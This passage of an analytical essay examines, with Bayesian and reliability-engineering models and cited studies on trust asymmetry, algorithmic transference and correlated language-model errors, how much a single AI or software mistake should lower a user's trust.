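Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions in the morality and ability domains*, use frequency to explain why people update their impressions of honesty and ability differently. People give more weight to behaviour they think is rare, and they think great skill and serious wrongdoing are both rare. On this account, the asymmetry for ability should reverse for a machine that is nearly always right, and its failures should count for more than its successes because they are rarer.

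Item response theory gives a similar answer, but it depends on the task. In the two-system example, the likelihood ratio of a failure (in favour of "weak") and that of a success (in favour of "strong") always multiply to about 20. At a difficulty of 0.5, halfway between the two abilities, they are equal. Failures are more informative on easier tasks and successes are more informative on harder ones:

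| Task | Failure, in favour of "weak" | Success, in favour of "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Hard | 1.9 | 10.5 |

Succeeding at a hard task therefore offsets most of the effect of failing an easy one. The probability that the assistant is weak rises from 20% to 79% when it fails an easy task, then falls to 26% when it succeeds at a hard one. The probability would also be 26% if the assistant had passed the easy task and failed the hard one, so once the user has seen both results, it doesn't matter which task the assistant failed.

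This weakens the argument considerably for anyone who has a long record of the assistant's work. Three medium successes before the easy failure would leave the probability of "weak" at only 10%, and twenty easy successes would leave it at 1%. The ability model can justify a heavy loss of trust in a new assistant, but after several weeks of good work it implies that the user should treat the car wash answer as an unlucky miss by a strong system. She can reject that conclusion only by questioning the model, for instance because twenty similar letters are not twenty independent tests.

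Critics who cite the car wash failure and defenders who cite success on a hard proof both assume that tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for machines. If human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty, a success has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 whether the task was a hard proof or a simple sum.

The user's reaction can also keep her from finding out she was wrong. After the blunder she may give the assistant only simple jobs, and it takes about nine easy successes to offset one easy failure. Computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question based on earlier answers, have a similar problem. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) shows that early mistakes can make such a test underestimate able students considerably, even with 45 questions.

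### Careless mistakes and lucky guesses

Able students sometimes miss easy questions through carelessness. The Rasch model does not allow for this, so its strong system almost never fails a trivial task. Suppose instead that both systems slip on 2% of the tasks they would otherwise get right. The likelihood ratio for failing the easy task then falls from 15 to 7.5. For a trivial task, with a difficulty of −6, it falls from 20 to 1.3, because slips now cause most of both systems' failures. Failing the trivial task therefore raises the probability that the system is weak only from 20% to 25%, a smaller rise than after failing a hard task. Failure on the trivial task is rare, at about 2% of attempts, yet it gives the user almost no evidence of low ability, so rarity alone does not make an error diagnostic.

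Jian, Dai and Deng (2021) show how much the scoring rule matters in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*. In their example, hypothetical students took a ten-question test with difficulties from −4 to 4. All the students in the table missed the five harder questions, and all but the first also missed one of the five easier ones. The plain model is the Rasch formula with a separate slope for each question. The second adds a 20% chance of guessing right, and the third also caps the chance of success at 95% to allow for slips.

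| Easier question missed | Plain model | With guessing | With guessing and slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Difficulty 0 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| Difficulty −1 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.35 |
| Difficulty −2 | −0.76 | −1.44 | −1.82 |
| Difficulty −3 | −0.76 | −1.57 | −0.54 |
| Difficulty −4 | −0.76 | −1.64 | −0.19 |

In the plain model, which of the easier questions a student missed does not matter, for the same reason that it did not matter which of two tasks the assistant failed. If the model allows for guessing, missing the easiest question lowers the estimate of the student's ability the most, because the right answers to harder questions may have been luck and no longer make up for the miss. Memorised answers could have the same effect for a chat assistant. If the model also allows for slips, missing the easiest question barely lowers the estimate.

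Allowing for slips may seldom matter when scoring human students. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added this allowance to the scoring of four real data sets. It improved the fit in only two and generally left ability estimates unchanged. This may not hold for language models, whose failures can depend on things that would hardly affect a student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format and output limits among these, and concludes that failing a single test does not prove that a model lacks a capacity.

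Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of anxiety. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers apply this distinction unevenly to language models, readily doubting that good performance shows competence but seldom doubting that bad performance shows a lack of it.

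The distinction is more useful to a researcher studying what a model can do than to a user who has to rely on it. If her assistant has learned that a car wash requires a car but still recommends walking, that knowledge doesn't help her. She also can't assume that all systems slip equally often. If weak systems slipped on 10% of tasks and strong ones on 2%, failing the trivial task would again have a likelihood ratio of about 5, and the probability that the system is weak would rise to 57%.

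## The case that one rare error can reveal a hidden flaw

An error on a trivial task can be strong evidence of a flaw if flawed systems make such errors far more often than sound ones, even though it is weak evidence of low ability. How much a user should learn from the error depends on how error rates vary between systems. If most systems are excellent and a few have a serious defect, a single error may be enough to suggest that the user has a defective one.

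Suppose the user from the car wash example buys a new program that copies figures from invoices into her spreadsheet. Of such programs, 95% are sound and get 1 invoice in 1,000 wrong. The other 5% have a flaw, such as misreading a common date format, and get 1 in 20 wrong. She knows how common each type is but can't tell from the outside which one she has, so her prior is a mixture of the two.

### Two users who agree until the first error

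Before she uses the program, she should expect an error rate of about 0.35% (0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%). Then the first invoice comes out wrong. A flawed program is 50 times as likely as a sound one to get an invoice wrong, so the odds of a flaw rise from 1:19 to 50:19, and the probability rises from 5% to 72%. She should now expect an error rate of 3.65%, more than ten times the earlier figure.

A colleague starts with the same expected error rate but uses the Beta-binomial (counting) model, with a prior equivalent to 1,000 trials. After the same error, he expects a rate of 0.44%, so their estimates now differ by a factor of eight.

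The colleague's prior is a single smooth hump around 0.35%, a rate that no program in the example has. It gives almost no probability to a 5% rate, so he has to attribute the error to bad luck. People often choose smooth priors like this because they are mathematically convenient. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that this adds unjustified assumptions. These do little harm when data are plentiful, but they can determine the result when there have been few failures or none.

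The smoothness itself is not to blame for the colleague's small reaction. In any model with a fixed but unknown error rate, one error changes the expected rate as follows:

> new expected rate = old expected rate + (variance of the rate ÷ old expected rate)

The variance measures how widely the prior spreads over possible error rates. A smooth Beta prior worth only 29 trials has the same variance as the mixture, and it also gives 3.65% after one error. The two models differ in what should happen next:

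| Model | Expected error rate before | After one error | Right answers in a row that undo the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, prior worth 1,000 trials | 0.35% | 0.44% | 289 |
| Counting, prior worth 29 trials | 0.35% | 3.65% | 289 |
| Mixture of sound and flawed | 0.35% | 3.65% | 78 |

In the mixture, each right answer multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.951, so 78 right answers cancel the factor of 50. The mixture therefore predicts that trust will fall steeply and then recover fairly quickly. A user who defends her distrust with this model should be willing to give it up after 78 correct invoices. If she is still just as suspicious after 300, the mixture does not explain her behaviour.

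### When the record is already long

In the mixture, as in the ability model, a long record of good work should protect the program's reputation:

| Right answers before the error | Probability of a flaw before it | Probability of a flaw after it | Expected error rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 72% | 3.65% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 18% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 0.18% |
| 200 | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

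A flawed program would almost certainly have made a mistake within 200 invoices. If a program processes that many correctly and then makes an error, it is almost certainly a sound program that had bad luck.

A record of right answers is evidence against a flaw only if it includes cases the flaw would affect. Suppose the flaw affects only invoices in a foreign currency, which make up 1 in 100 of the user's invoices. A flawed program errs on 5% of those and a sound one on 0.1%, and the two perform equally well on all others. Her 200 right answers then include only about two relevant tests, and an error on a foreign invoice raises the probability of a flaw to 70%. A flaw can therefore stay hidden despite a long record, but the error justifies distrust only on foreign invoices, so she should check those and keep trusting the program with the rest, as in Gans's model of gaps.

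### Systems that change

A long record of success also loses value if the system may have changed since. The company behind a chat assistant can replace the underlying model overnight, and the earlier successes are then evidence about a model the user no longer has.

Suppose a sound program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming flawed before each invoice, perhaps through a faulty update, and then stays flawed. However many right answers the user has seen, the probability of a flaw never falls below about 2%, because the program may have become flawed recently. One error then raises the probability to 51%. If the program could not change, one error after 200 right answers would raise it to only 0.01%. If the chance of becoming flawed is 1 in 10,000, one error raises the probability from 0.2% to 9%.

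Statisticians call the moment of such a change a *change point*, and its probability at each step the *hazard rate*. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) shows that in a world with change points, an exact Bayesian learner updates her beliefs at a speed that depends on surprise. She adjusts only a little after an expected result, but a result that fits poorly with what she has come to believe suggests that the world has changed, so she should rely less on old data and more on new.

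This is a respectable reason to react strongly to a surprising error, but it depends on the hazard rate, which the learner must know or estimate. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) tests a simpler rule that reacts to surprise without using the hazard rate. The rule performed nearly optimally, but its estimates became more volatile where the true value never changed. A user who treats every odd answer as a sign of a bad update would likewise adapt quickly to real changes but lose trust needlessly when nothing has changed.

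Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in data from self-driving cars. They applied models of software improvement to 51 months of test reports from Waymo, covering 528 times a human driver had to take over. These models can extrapolate a trend well, but the latest update may have made the software much worse, and the forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider such models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe.

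### A perfect record that one failure ends

In some mixtures, one of the types never fails. Engineers use this idea to assess safety systems. In the early 1990s, British assessors had to judge the emergency shutdown system for the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Either of its two parts can shut the reactor down. The main part ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no mistakes. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

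Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a backup component "possibly perfect" if it may never have a critical failure from a design fault, however long it runs. They prove that the chance of the main part and the backup failing together is at most the main part's chance of failure multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. If the main part fails once in 1,000 emergencies and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the whole system fails at most once in 100,000 emergencies.

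A clean record is very reassuring when a system might be fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a safety system in a fleet of cars with a 50% chance of being fault-free. If the fleet runs for a year without a failure, the probability of a second such year is above 80%, even on the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty system fails. The probability stays high because a system that fails often would have failed already, and one that rarely fails will probably survive another year. The worst case is a faulty system with a 41% chance of getting through a year, which gives a probability of 83%.

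A single failure removes this reassurance. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a component is perfect and a 10% chance that it fails 1% of the time, which makes the expected failure rate 0.1%. After one failure, the assessor knows the component is not perfect, and the expected rate rises to 1%. In the invoice example, 78 successes offset the failure, but here no number of successes can, because they cannot make it possible again that the component is perfect.

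It can be reasonable to believe that a hard-wired switch might be perfect if engineers have analysed it in full. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects that belief for self-driving cars because their software relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task. The same reasoning applies to chat assistants.

### Assuming the worst

People who assess dangerous machines seldom know enough to specify a full prior. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software has seen few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

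*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a method for this situation. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as being 90% sure that a car meets its safety target. Many priors fit that statement, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the machine after the evidence is in. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a statement of this kind, this prior puts all its probability on two failure rates, one good and one bad.

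They apply the method to a company that aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If the assessor is 90% sure that the company has succeeded, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With a classical statistical test, which ignores prior knowledge, they would need 275 million miles.

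The conservative method loses its advantage after one death. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the classical test then requires 243 million miles in total, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion. The prior behind the larger figure assigns a 90% probability to a rate of one death in 10^15 miles, the lowest the researchers thought physically possible, and a 10% probability to a rate of 4.12 per billion. One death is about four million times as likely under the higher rate, so it takes billions of safe miles to outweigh it.

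The details of the prior matter even more in a later example. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. It makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. The number of further correct decisions that would restore 95% confidence depends on what the assessor assumed:

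| What the assessor assumes | Correct decisions needed after one mistake |
|---|---|
| Treats all mistakes as one kind | about 10 billion |
| Separates the two kinds, each with a rate of at least 1 in 10^15 | about 10 trillion |
| Separates them, and allows that a good monitor may never make one of them | no number is enough |

The last row repeats the argument from perfection for one type of error. Its worst prior includes good monitors that never make the kind of mistake that occurred, so the mistake proves that this monitor is not one of them.

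These figures show a regulator how bad things could be, given what can be proved. They do not show how much trust a person should lose after one failure, because an observer who wants the most accurate estimate has no reason to choose the worst prior that her knowledge allows. The worst prior also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that a prior that is cautious for one purpose can be too optimistic for another. For example, assuming that any faulty component fails nearly every time sounds pessimistic, but a single success would then convince an assessor that the component is perfect.

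### When one loss changes the expected size of the next

Errors also differ in how much damage they do. A quantity is *fat-tailed* if larger values become rarer so slowly that a few extreme cases can make up much of the total. Financial losses are often fat-tailed, but human height is not, because no one is 100 times as tall as anyone else.

The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is m, the probability of a loss larger than x is:

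> P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

A smaller *a* means a fatter tail, and for *a* above 1 the average loss is *a* × *m* / (*a* − 1). Suppose each mistake by a bookkeeping program costs at least $100. If *a* is 3, the average loss is $150, and one loss in a million is above $10,000. If *a* is 1.1, the average is $1,100, and about 6 losses in 1,000 are above $10,000. Those 6 losses account for 63% of all the money lost.

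Now suppose the user thinks there is a 5% chance that her program has the fat tail and a 95% chance that it has the thin one. The table shows how the first loss changes her expectations:

| First loss | Probability of the fat tail | Expected size of the next loss |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | $198 |
| $100 | 1.9% | $168 |
| $200 | 6.7% | $214 |
| $10,000 | 99.2% | $1,092 |

A loss of $10,000 is over 2,000 times as likely under the fat tail, so a single one is almost enough to show that the tail is fat. Small losses are weak evidence, and even a run of them is not very reassuring, because with the fat tail there is still a 53% chance that none of the first 100 losses will be above $10,000. A user who has seen many cheap mistakes may not yet have seen the kind that accounts for most of the cost.

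In this model, the large loss changes how much she should expect to lose from an error, but not her estimate of how often the program errs. This reasoning has little bearing on the car wash answer, which was memorable but would have led only to a short walk.

### Accidents as signals

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that an accident matters partly because of what it signals about the technology. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, because the public already knows roughly how dangerous they are. A much smaller accident at a nuclear plant can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it did great damage to the American nuclear industry.

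In a mixture model, a large loss of trust after one accident can be reasonable. The prior on a familiar technology's risk is narrow, so one more accident is roughly what everyone expected. The prior for a new technology is wide, so an accident that kills the same number of people can be more informative and shift belief a long way.

The same point weakens Woods's complaint about Arizona's response to the Uber crash. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in 92 million miles. Suppose a company's test cars have driven 3 million miles. If they were as safe as human drivers, the chance of any death would be only about 3%. A death is therefore considerable evidence that they are less safe, whereas a governor learns almost nothing new about human drivers from the thousandth death they cause.

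Slovic also proposed an *asymmetry principle*, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence came from people's reactions to news about nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) attributes conflicts over risk to technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, not to public ignorance or irrationality. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events also affected their trust more than positive ones did.

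The surveys cannot show that this reaction is biased, because the counting model and the invoice mixture produce the same pattern. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions depended on their initial trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. We would expect this result if people followed Bayes' rule, but also if they stubbornly refused to change their minds.

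### How much depends on the assumptions

The 72% in the invoice example depends on a base rate that few users know, the 5% of programs that are flawed:

| Share of programs that are flawed | Probability of a flaw after one error | Expected error rate after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.33% |
| 1% | 34% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 72% | 3.65% |
| 20% | 93% | 4.6% |

It isn't even clear which population the share refers to. Littlewood and Rushby faced this question about a single safety system and suggested imagining all the programs that the same problem and development process might have produced. The probability of imperfection is then the fraction of those programs that are imperfect. This defines the probability, but a user can't calculate it by counting because the programs are hypothetical.

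A critic can also point out that the model allows almost any reaction. Two users could both expect an overall error rate of 0.35%, and a rate of 0.1% from sound programs, but make different assumptions about flawed ones. If the first user assumes that 27% of programs are flawed and that those err 1% of the time, one error raises her expected rate to 0.8%. If the second assumes that 0.5% are flawed and that those err half the time, the same error raises his expected rate to 36%, more than 40 times as high. Someone who has already lost trust can therefore find assumptions that justify the loss.

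Professional assessors have this problem too. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out how many test runs a program needs before an assessor can be about 99% sure that it will handle the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 runs if none fails and 9,229 if one does. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, between that and a chosen boundary, and above the boundary. If the boundary is 1 in 10,000, the worst case consistent with those probabilities requires 52,320 runs when one fails. If the boundary is above about 2.2 in 10,000, no number of runs is enough. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of these boundaries over the other.

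This objection is serious when someone uses a mixture as an excuse after the event, but less so if she chose her numbers beforehand or checks whether her conclusion holds under reasonable changes to them. In the table above, she should think the program is probably flawed if the share is 5% or 20%, but not if it is 1% or less. If she can't rule out 1%, she should investigate before deciding.

People can also confuse the harm an error does with the information it provides. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) starts from the observation that risks experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large effects on society. The damage an error does may depend on where it happens to occur. If the invoice program misplaces a decimal point, the result may be a harmless draft or a ruinous payment, and the user will remember the payment far longer.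 But if sound and flawed programs are equally likely to make that slip on a large invoice, the size of the payment has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the user should be as suspicious after the harmless draft as after the ruinous payment. Slovic's signal value has the same weakness, because people can take an accident as a warning when it isn't one.

### The data that would settle it

In principle, someone could measure all of these numbers. Measuring the share of flawed programs requires testing many programs on the same kind of task. A single program's accuracy isn't enough, and neither is the average across programs, because both users in the invoice example agreed on the average. If a tester ran each program on 100 invoices, a flawed one would have a 96% chance of making at least two errors, compared with 0.5% for a sound one. The tester could then sort the programs by whether they made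 at least two errors and count the flawed ones.

A more direct method, which does not require defining a flaw, is to take the programs that got one randomly chosen invoice wrong and test each on another. The fraction that fail again is the expected error rate after one error. If it is close to 3.65%, the user was right to react strongly, and if it is close to 0.44%, her colleague was right not to. The second invoice must be a new one of the same general kind, because repeating the first would only show whether the program consistently gets that invoice wrong.

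Strigini and Povyakalo noted in 2013 that nobody had systematically collected failure rates for similar critical software products. They suggested using the history of earlier products made by the same process, but a product that ran for years without failing may still contain a fault that nothing triggered. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test the theory used to predict failure-free operation from an assessor's confidence that software has no faults.

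The other extensions need their own records. To estimate a hazard rate, someone has to run the same private set of questions before and after each update and record how often performance drops. The tail of a loss distribution is the hardest to estimate, because the information comes from large losses, which are rare. With the fat tail in the bookkeeping example, a firm would have to record about 160 losses to expect one above $10,000.

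## Whether copied machine errors deserve a harsher judgment than human ones

Critics have another reason to judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's, which is that thousands of firms may run copies of the program in the invoice example. A clerk who misreads a date may have slept badly, and the clerk at the next firm will probably read it correctly. If the program misreads the date, every copy may do the same wherever that date format appears. On this view, the "asymmetrical forgiveness" that Sunstein and Gaffe describe is partly reasonable, because one machine error is a sign of others, which multiply the harm.

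How well one error predicts another depends on the average failure rate, p, and on the correlation, r, between failures on the same task. The correlation is 0 if failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. When one worker, human or machine, has failed a task, the probability that a second will fail it too is:

> P(second fails, given that the first failed) = p + r × (1 − p)

Suppose clerks and copies of a program each misread 1% of invoices. If the correlation between clerks' errors is 0.05, a second clerk has about a 6% chance of misreading an invoice that the first one misread. If the correlation between the copies' errors is 0.9, a second copy has about a 90% chance of misreading an invoice that the first copy misread.

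But the correlation does not change the expected number of errors. Suppose 1,000 firms receive the same invoice, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If their clerks fail independently, about 10 firms will get it wrong. If the firms run copies that always fail together, there is a 1% chance that all of them get it wrong and a 99% chance that none do, which is still 10 on average. Correlation does have a practical drawback, because a second copy can't catch the first one's mistake the way a second clerk can.

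The two cases differ once someone has seen an error. She should expect about 10 of the other 999 firms to have made the same mistake if clerks did the work, and all 999 if copies of the program did. This is a good reason to warn the other firms and to stop using the program on such invoices, but not to think that the program makes more mistakes than clerks do.

### A thousand reports of one error

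Now suppose all 1,000 firms complain online about the same misread invoice. The total harm is 1,000 times what one firm suffered, but the complaints are close to a single piece of evidence about the program's reliability, because identical copies would have failed together whether the program was sound or flawed. In the previous section's mixture, one error raised the probability of a flaw from 5% to 72%. A reader who counted a second report of the same error as new evidence would multiply the odds by 50 again and reach 99%, when the probability should stay at 72%.

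For correlated sources in general, statisticians calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the ones at hand. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, take the formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging n sources divides the variance by n. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r, averaging divides the variance by only n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

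| Correlation between sources | 10 sources are worth | 1,000 sources are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, even a million sources are worth no more than two independent ones.

Copies are much more informative when they work on different tasks. If 1,000 firms each run the program on 1,000 different invoices, they test it a million times, far more than anyone could test a clerk. But complaints are hard to interpret without knowing both the number of uses and the share of errors that firms report. Over a million invoices, a sound program would make about 1,000 errors and a flawed one about 50,000. So 1,000 complaints would suggest a sound program if firms report every error, but a flawed one if they report only 1 in 50.

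### How far people generalise a machine's failure

People also generalise from one AI system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Participants learned of a failure by either an algorithm or a person working for a government agency, then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to fail elsewhere.

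In one study, participants read that the state of Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. When an algorithm had made the decision, they rated the likelihood that an algorithm in Kentucky would make wrong calculations at 5.32 on a seven-point scale. When a person had made it, they rated the likelihood that a person in Kentucky would do so at 4.84. Participants with a background in technology showed a similar gap. Longoni and colleagues call this wider generalisation *algorithmic transference*.

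Their explanation is that people see AI systems as more alike than human workers. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 and that of human workers at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the transference. In another study, some participants read that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This information should not have narrowed the gap if participants had only expected algorithms to be worse than people.

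The researchers also tested whether people excuse human failures by blaming passing circumstances, such as a bad day, and found that this did not explain the gap. But they asked why the person or algorithm did the task, for example from intrinsic or extrinsic motivation, not why they failed at it. The idea that people treat human errors as lapses therefore remains largely untested.

Transference is reasonable to the extent that the systems really are alike. Suppose the user's invoice program has made one error, so she gives it a 72% chance of being flawed, and she is considering a rival program. If there is a probability s that the two programs are effectively the same product underneath, and the rival otherwise has the usual 5% chance of a flaw, then:

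> P(rival is flawed) = s × 72% + (1 − s) × 5%

The rival has a 12% chance of being flawed if s is 10%, and a 39% chance if s is 50%. The participants reasoned in the right direction from their belief about similarity, so whether they were biased depends largely on whether that belief was true.

Longoni and colleagues doubt that people were justified in judging one government agency's algorithm by another's failure, because agencies hire various contractors or build their own systems. However, their article appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched. Two agencies that now build on the same language model can share its faults, whichever contractors they hire. Most of the failures in the studies were also much larger than a single vivid mistake, because an algorithm or a person got most of a state's calculations wrong.

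### Whether AI systems really fail alike

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

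Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same system or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures coincide.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% we would expect if each firm had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be due to error, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of being judged fairly elsewhere.

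The agreement figures describe which wrong answers models choose when both fail, not how often both fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Switching to another provider may not help much, since the correlation between failures on a mixed set of tests was 0.46 for models from different families, compared with 0.53 for models from the same family.

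Because language models' errors are correlated, many answers can carry only as much information as about one or two independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for two from different models. Thirty answers from one model carried as much information as 1.10 independent answers, and 30 from different models as much as 1.65. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models acting as judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges.

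But models do not always fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. A second model can therefore be right when the first is wrong, but agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right.

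In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no events. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every forecaster's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose two people invent their forecasts independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen. Both forecasts will be too high when the answer is no and too low when it is yes, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence of shared faults by itself, and the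 human range is comparable only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

### The objection from shared difficulty

Models' errors can be correlated even when the models have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two students, working independently, each miss 5% of the questions in the easy half of a test and 55% in the hard half. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.30.

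In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two sources of multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues used, fitting an item response model that allowed questions to differ in difficulty. The correlations shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, it treated whatever those models all got wrong as hard, and the correlation between them seemed to vanish. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough model of difficulty and ability can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that some monoculture exists in the larger collection, where models clustered by developer, and that the results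 from the other collection are inconclusive.

The cause of the correlation hardly matters to someone deciding whether to try a rival assistant on a question that hers has failed. If the question is hard for models in general, the rival will probably fail it too. The cause does matter when she compares machines with people, because if a question is hard for everyone, people will also tend to fail it together, and the shared failure is no reason to judge machines more harshly than people.

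The car wash question is different because people find it easy and most models failed it. A difficulty score based only on models' answers would class it as hard, so their shared failure would no longer count as monoculture. Jo and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a raw correlation as a measure of how similar models are, but it does not excuse shared failures on questions that people answer easily.

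A fair comparison requires people and models to answer the same questions, with agreement measured the same way for both. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) points out that an earlier study measured agreement differently for people and models, so its results could not show which group agreed more. Wenger and Kenett, as cited by Kim and colleagues, did make this comparison for creative tasks and found that models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were. But creative tasks have no right answer, so this finding does not show that models share more errors than people do.

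### Machine errors that do not repeat

Chat assistants usually generate text partly at random, so two users who ask the same question can get different answers. Some machine errors are therefore more like a clerk's occasional lapse than a fault in every copy. This weakens the argument from copying, which depends on a model making the same mistake whenever it receives the same input.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how much of a model's error is random. In most of their tests they ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

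> error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is random.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more random the longer the models spent reasoning or acting, across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The effect of model size depended on the task's difficulty. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as random or more so. They tested models from the summer of 2025, so the proportions of random and consistent errors may have changed since.

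These results support the argument from copying mainly for short, easy questions, such as the one about the car wash, where a large model's mistake is more likely to be systematic. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model, which fits this pattern because they had switched off the models' extended reasoning. The argument is weaker when an assistant makes a mistake during a task of several hours, because another run might well avoid it. Asking the same question in several new conversations is an easy way to check whether an error is systematic.

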